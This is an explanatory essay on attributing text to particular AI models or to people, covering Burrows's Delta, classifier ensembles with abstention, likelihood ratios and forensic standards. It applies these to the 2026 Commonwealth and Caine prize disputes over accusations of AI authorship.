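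*Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human--LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) tested detection methods on 1,445 stories and essays that 63 volunteers had written with a model's help. The paper's own method outperformed trained classifiers by a wider margin on these documents than on artificial mixtures. This suggests that the classifiers had trouble with real collaboration, possibly in part because their training data was artificial.

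Dividing a text into windows helps only if the person and the model wrote different parts of it. If a model has polished every sentence of a person's draft, each window contains roughly the same mixture as the whole text, so dividing the text increases the sampling error without separating the two sources.

### A changing human baseline

Attributing text to people or models also requires samples of human writing, which is changing. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarises a study in Nature Human Behaviour of more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, social media posts and political speeches. Variation in writing style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and greater use of language models was associated with further declines in the complexity of language. The study also found that people's personal traits were harder to infer from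 their writing after a model had edited it.

The timing suggests that language models caused at least some of the change. People may be letting models write or edit their texts, or they may be picking up the models' habits themselves. If people are using models, a collection of supposedly human writing from 2026 contains some AI text. If they are picking up the habits, the work of someone who has never used a model could still look partly AI-written when compared with human writing from 2020.

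Less variation also changes Delta, which divides each difference in a word's frequency by the standard deviation of that frequency. In van Nuenen's study, Claude's rewriting reduced the variance of the typical style feature by 26%, which lowers its standard deviation by about 14%. If the same happened to the frequency of "the" in the comparison texts, the same difference between two sources would add 16% more to Delta.

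Every set of human texts the editor could use has a drawback. Writing from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human, but it reflects older habits. Recent writing better matches the passage's date, but it may contain undisclosed AI text. Drafts that people wrote under supervision would avoid both problems, but an editor is unlikely to have many in the right genre.

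## From the closest match to a justified claim

Suppose the editor has collected recent samples from eight models, matched them to the passage in genre and length, and found that Claude has the smallest Delta. Before telling anyone that Claude wrote the passage, the editor needs to know how often Claude has the smallest Delta for passages it did not write.

### Why there is always a closest match

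One candidate always has the smallest Delta, even if the editor submits a page of Dickens.

Trained classifiers have the same problem in a less obvious form. Most give each candidate a score and convert the scores into probabilities with the formula that language models use for tokens. If three candidates score 6, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. Suppose that another text is unlike anything in the training data and the scores are −4, −9 and −10. The probabilities are the same, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A probability of 99% can therefore mean that one candidate fits much better than the others, even though none fits well.

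### Letting a method abstain

To avoid this, the editor can allow the answer "none of these". With Delta, that means setting a limit on how far a passage can be from a candidate's profile. The editor takes n passages that Claude is known to have written, similar to the questioned one in length and genre, and measures how far each is from a profile built without it. If k of them are at least as far away as the questioned passage, then

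$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

If three of 99 known passages are at least as far away, p is 4%. An editor who rules out candidates with a p of 5% or less would rule out Claude. This rule wrongly excludes the true source about 5% of the time, provided the known passages are comparable. Applied to every candidate, it can leave one name, several or none. The editor should abstain unless exactly one remains.

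The 5% doesn't measure how often the rule accepts a model that isn't on the list. That rate depends on how closely the missing model resembles a listed one, so the editor has to test the rule on models deliberately left off the list. Even a very close match can be wrong, since a mixture of two sources can resemble a third.

A language model acting as judge can also state its confidence, and the editor can ignore answers below a chosen level. *Frontier models need only one text* shows how much this can help in naming human authors. On recent public texts, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 27% of the time. When it reported at least 25% confidence, which it did for a quarter of its answers, it was right 87% of the time. However, stated confidence needs checking for each judge. Fable 5.2's average confidence was 17%, lower than its accuracy, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average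 confidence of the models tested but performed very poorly.

### Three classifiers that must agree

Another way to abstain is to require agreement between several classifiers. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, who work at Copyleaks, which sells AI detection, tested this in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained three classifiers, with different designs and different samples of English text, to recognise writing by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models. Their system names a model family only when all three classifiers agree.

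The test set had 50,000 texts from each family:

| Method | Average false-positive rate | Texts without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier I | 0.52% | 0% |
| Classifier II | 0.22% | 0% |
| Classifier III | 0.78% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 0.18% | 0% |
| Unanimous vote | 0.04% | 1.06% |

The unanimous system's precision was 0.9988 and its false-positive rate was 0.0004, both calculated without the 2,113 texts on which the classifiers disagreed. The false-positive rate is an average over the four families. Claude's rate, for example, is the share of Gemini, Llama and OpenAI texts that the system attributed to Claude. Of the system's 197,887 answers, 234 were wrong, or 0.12%, which is about three times the false-positive rate.

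That is still a very low error rate, but agreement between the classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems. Individually, they were wrong on about 1.6%, 0.6% and 2.4% of the texts. If their mistakes had been independent, we would expect all three to misclassify the same text less than once in the whole test, but they agreed on the same wrong answer 234 times. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are partly correlated.

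They then tried four models that the classifiers had not seen in training, using 13,000 prompts from public collections:

| Model | No agreement | Attributed to OpenAI | Attributed to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 100% | | |
| Phi-4 | 99.3% | | |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 26% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.7% | 74.2% | |

The system abstained almost perfectly on Grok-1 and Phi-4. Grok-1 was probably easy because xAI released it without training it to follow instructions, so its text would be unlike a chat assistant's. Phi-4 is a more interesting case because when Sun and colleagues removed ChatGPT from their list of candidates, their classifier attributed most of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4. Phi-4 may have been the closest remaining candidate but still not very similar to ChatGPT.

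Unfamiliar prompts might also explain some of the disagreement, since Bitton and colleagues do not report how the system handled Claude's or Gemini's answers to the same 13,000 prompts. But prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the classifiers usually agreed about DeepSeek-R1.

Abstention failed for about three-quarters of DeepSeek-R1's texts, which passed the unanimity test and were misattributed. Bitton and colleagues interpret this as strong stylistic similarity to OpenAI's models and say that it raises questions about the cause, but they don't claim to have shown distillation. Requiring unanimity mainly protects against unlisted models that write unlike every candidate, and does little against those that resemble one, which are the most likely to cause a false attribution.

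### What an answer of "Anthropic" is worth

The likelihood ratio, which Mosteller and Wallace calculated from counts of "upon", also works for a judge's answers. If E is the evidence, here the judge's answer, the ratio is

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid \text{Claude wrote the text})}{P(E \mid \text{another source wrote the text})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way and should change nobody's mind.

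The ratio can be estimated from the answers that Claude Fable 5.2 gave in Desai and colleagues' test of 34 models. Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for 297 of about 299 texts by Anthropic models and for 290 of the 2,243 others, so

$$LR = \frac{297/299}{290/2243} = \frac{0.993}{0.129} \approx 7.7$$

To find the probability that Claude wrote a text, the editor also needs a prior probability, meaning how likely that seemed before Fable 5.2's answer. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is about 7.7 here. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which become about 0.85 to 1, or a probability of 46%. A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, which become 7.7 to 1, or about 88%.

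So after the same answer, one editor puts the chance that Claude is the source slightly below 50%, while another is fairly confident that it is. Neither can treat Fable 5.2's 99% recall as the probability that the answer is right, because recall is only the numerator of the ratio.

How high the probability should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a false claim cost c_f and a missed true one cost c_m. At probability p, making the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_f and staying silent has an expected cost of p·c_m. Making the claim is better only if

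$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed one, an accusation should have at least a 95% probability of being correct. That requires a likelihood ratio of 19 if the prior probability is 50%, and 171 if it is 10%. An answer from Fable 5.2 provides a ratio well below both. It may be enough for an investigator choosing which provider to contact first, because a mistake there does little harm.

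Asking a second judge does not necessarily help. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made the same mistakes as Fable 5.2 about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Multiplying the judges' ratios together would treat a shared mistake as independent confirmation.

### Which other models are in circulation

The figure of 7.7 is not a fixed property of Fable 5.2, because the bottom half of the ratio depends on who else might have written the text. The same test gives very different values for different alternatives:

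| If Claude did not write it, who did? | Share that Fable 5.2 called "Anthropic" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Google models | 0 of 674 | at least about 220 |
| All other models in the test | 12.9% | 7.7 |
| The other eight companies' models | 18.5% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K3 | at least 89% | at most 1.1 |

(With no mistakes in 674 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, so the ratio in the first row is a cautious lower limit.)

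Fable 5.2's answer is strong evidence for Claude if the only real alternative is GPT or Gemini, but almost no evidence if the alternative is Kimi K3. Bitton and colleagues' ensemble has the same weakness to a greater degree. By their counts, an answer of "OpenAI" has a likelihood ratio of about 1,900 when the alternatives are Claude, Gemini and Llama, but only about 1.3 when the alternative is DeepSeek-R1.

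In general, the bottom half of the ratio is a weighted average:

$$P(E \mid \text{not Claude}) = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here w_i is the share of non-Claude texts that come from source i, and f_i is how often the judge labels that source's texts as Claude's. Suppose that Claude writes 20% of the AI text that reaches the editor, OpenAI and Google models write 70%, and the other eight companies' models write 10%. The likelihood ratio is then about 43, and an answer of "Anthropic" is right 91% of the time. If the other companies' share grows to 40%, at the expense of OpenAI and Google, the ratio falls to about 11 and the answer is right only 73% of the time, even though Claude and the judge are unchanged.

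An editor rarely knows these shares, so it is sensible to calculate the answer under several plausible mixes and report the range. The counts also come from only 34 models, and a few of them have a large effect. Leaving out Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would raise the ratio from 7.7 to about 13 or more. Making the estimate much more dependable would require testing more models, not just more texts by the same ones.

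### What forensic science asks of evidence

Courts and forensic scientists have long dealt with experts who say that two things match. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, US federal judges should consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested an expert's method and its known or potential error rate. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting, tells experts to assess how probable their findings are under each side's account of events, not how probable each account is. The court decides between the accounts because it also hears the other evidence. ISO 21043, an international forensic science standard with parts on interpretation and reporting from 2025, also supports using likelihood ratios.

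For authorship, this comes to three demands:

- Someone should have validated the method on material like that in the case. For the editor, that means 500-word passages in the right genre, by current models, some of them edited or from models outside the list.
- The error rates from that validation should be known.
- If the expert reports a likelihood ratio, it should be calibrated. When a method reports a ratio of 10, that result should really be ten times as common among texts by the named source as among texts by others.

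A standard way to check calibration is the log-likelihood-ratio cost. It takes texts of known origin, of which N₁ are by the named source and N₂ are not, and calculates

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum penalises low ratios for texts the source wrote, and the second penalises high ratios for texts it did not write. A perfect method scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1.

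Fable 5.2's answers show what overconfidence costs. An analyst who reports 7.7 when it answers "Anthropic", and the corresponding ratio of 0.008 when it doesn't, scores 0.32 on the test itself. An analyst who is impressed by the 99% recall and reports 1,000 instead of 7.7 scores 0.67. The answers are the same, but the exaggerated ratio throws away about half of their value. (The score of 0.32 is slightly flattering, because the ratios come from the same texts.)

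### How the published methods compare

No published method described so far meets all three demands for a short passage of unknown origin. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin report no error rates for attribution by q and s, so their method does not meet the second demand. Sun et al. and Fu et al. measured error rates on thousands of texts, but mainly on unaltered text from a known list of models. On models outside that list, their methods misattributed text with high confidence or needed extra training.

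Ko and colleagues came closer to real conditions by testing their classifiers on new genres and later model versions, with answers of 90 to 220 words, but the true family was always among the candidates. Bitton and colleagues let their method abstain and tested it on four models outside the candidate set, but they did not test human writing or edited text. The models they used also date from early 2025 or before.

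Desai and colleagues tested current models without a list, and their counts are detailed enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. But their test of identifying the company behind a text used only unedited AI text, very little of it under 500 words. Burrows's Delta has a long record with human authors, but its distances are not likelihood ratios, and nobody seems to have measured its error rate on single short passages by current models.

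Bruckner's test of served models comes closest to meeting the standard, but it checks whether a served model is the one it is claimed to be and can't be used on a finished passage. It has a measured error rate for accepting or rejecting the claimed identity, and a customer can repeat it under the conditions of the case.

Validation on texts similar to the one in question matters even for very accurate methods. In detection tests by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged as AI-generated 0.1% of 9,687 English texts that people had certainly written. It flagged 3.4% of 812 news articles from November 2026 that Pangram had labelled human. Some of those articles may contain AI text, so the false-alarm rate for them is uncertain. But an expert who quoted 0.1% for a recent article could understate the risk many times over.

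### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In the dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, people acted on weaker evidence than this. They disagreed about whether a person or an AI had written "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad who had won the Caribbean regional prize. Naming a provider would have required the same kind of reasoning.

According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), the accusation spread after Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote on social media on 18 May that the story looked entirely AI-generated. Readers pointed to the story's dashes and its "not this, but that" descriptions. Others cited Pangram. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that Pangram had checked all the winning stories since 2012 and found at least some AI use in Nazir's and two other writers' stories.

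Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in the story's 3,385 words, or 8.3 per thousand. That rate isn't evidence until someone compares it with the rates in similar stories by people and by models. If a tenth of human literary stories and a fifth of AI ones had that many dashes, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. Nazir said that health conditions make long periods of typing impossible, so he dictates his writing to speech-to-text software. Stories that people typed might therefore not be the right comparison.

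Claude told Granta that a human had "almost certainly" not produced the story "unaided". Nobody had established how often that version of Claude would say the same about a prize-winning story by a person, so Granta could not calculate a likelihood ratio or treat "almost certainly" as the probability that the accusation was true. The verdict also covers everything from a fully generated story to one with minor AI corrections.

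Desai and colleagues partly defend the magazine, writing that it was "not naive, but just a few months early". Their results show that the best current models rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. But the accuracy of a model released in September doesn't show that an answer from a model available in May was reliable. On their sample of 860 documents, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out before the dispute, correctly judged who wrote the prose 84% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 5.5.

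The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, first said that without a reliable tool it "must operate on the principle of trust". Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that the foundation then examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that the writers had not used AI to create the winning stories. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) also reports that the foundation was satisfied no AI had been used. The foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, said it was also satisfied with the writers' testimony, according to the Guardian's account quoted in Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*.

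By then, Nazir had faced public accusations of fraud for weeks. Critics had also accused one of the judges of using AI to write her comments on the story, and Granta had ended the partnership it had held with the prize since 2012. James O'Sullivan, a literary scholar quoted in Global Voices, warned that such accusations would harm writers whose style happens to overlap with AI prose. He did not want a detector screenshot and a social media post to be enough to publicly name someone as a fraud.

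A similar case followed in October. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classified almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing, as AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Associated Press) that the organisers cleared him after interviews and an analysis of the metadata in his drafts. They will now ask publishers and shortlisted writers for declarations about AI use. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the writers accused in that year's literary prize disputes were nonwhite, which has led people to ask whether the accusations reflect bias. Answering that question requires a validation set that includes writers like those accused.

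The problem grows with the number of texts tested. The Commonwealth prize received 7,806 entries in 2026. If people had written all of them, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about eight authors, and one with a rate of 3.4% would flag about 265.

### Evidence from outside the text

An editor who needs to make a claim about a passage's source should therefore look for evidence that does not depend on its style:

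- **Provider logs** could show that a particular model generated the passage, if the provider kept them and is willing or legally required to search them.
- **A watermark** could identify a provider that uses one, although Bitton and colleagues note that watermarks work less well on factual answers and that small edits can weaken them.
- **The user's own chat history** could show the request, the model's answer and any later changes, if the user agrees to share it.
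- **Drafts, notes and file metadata** could show how a person developed the text over time, as they did for both prizes.
- **An interview** could test whether the author can explain the choices in the text, although a good explanation would not rule out help from a model.
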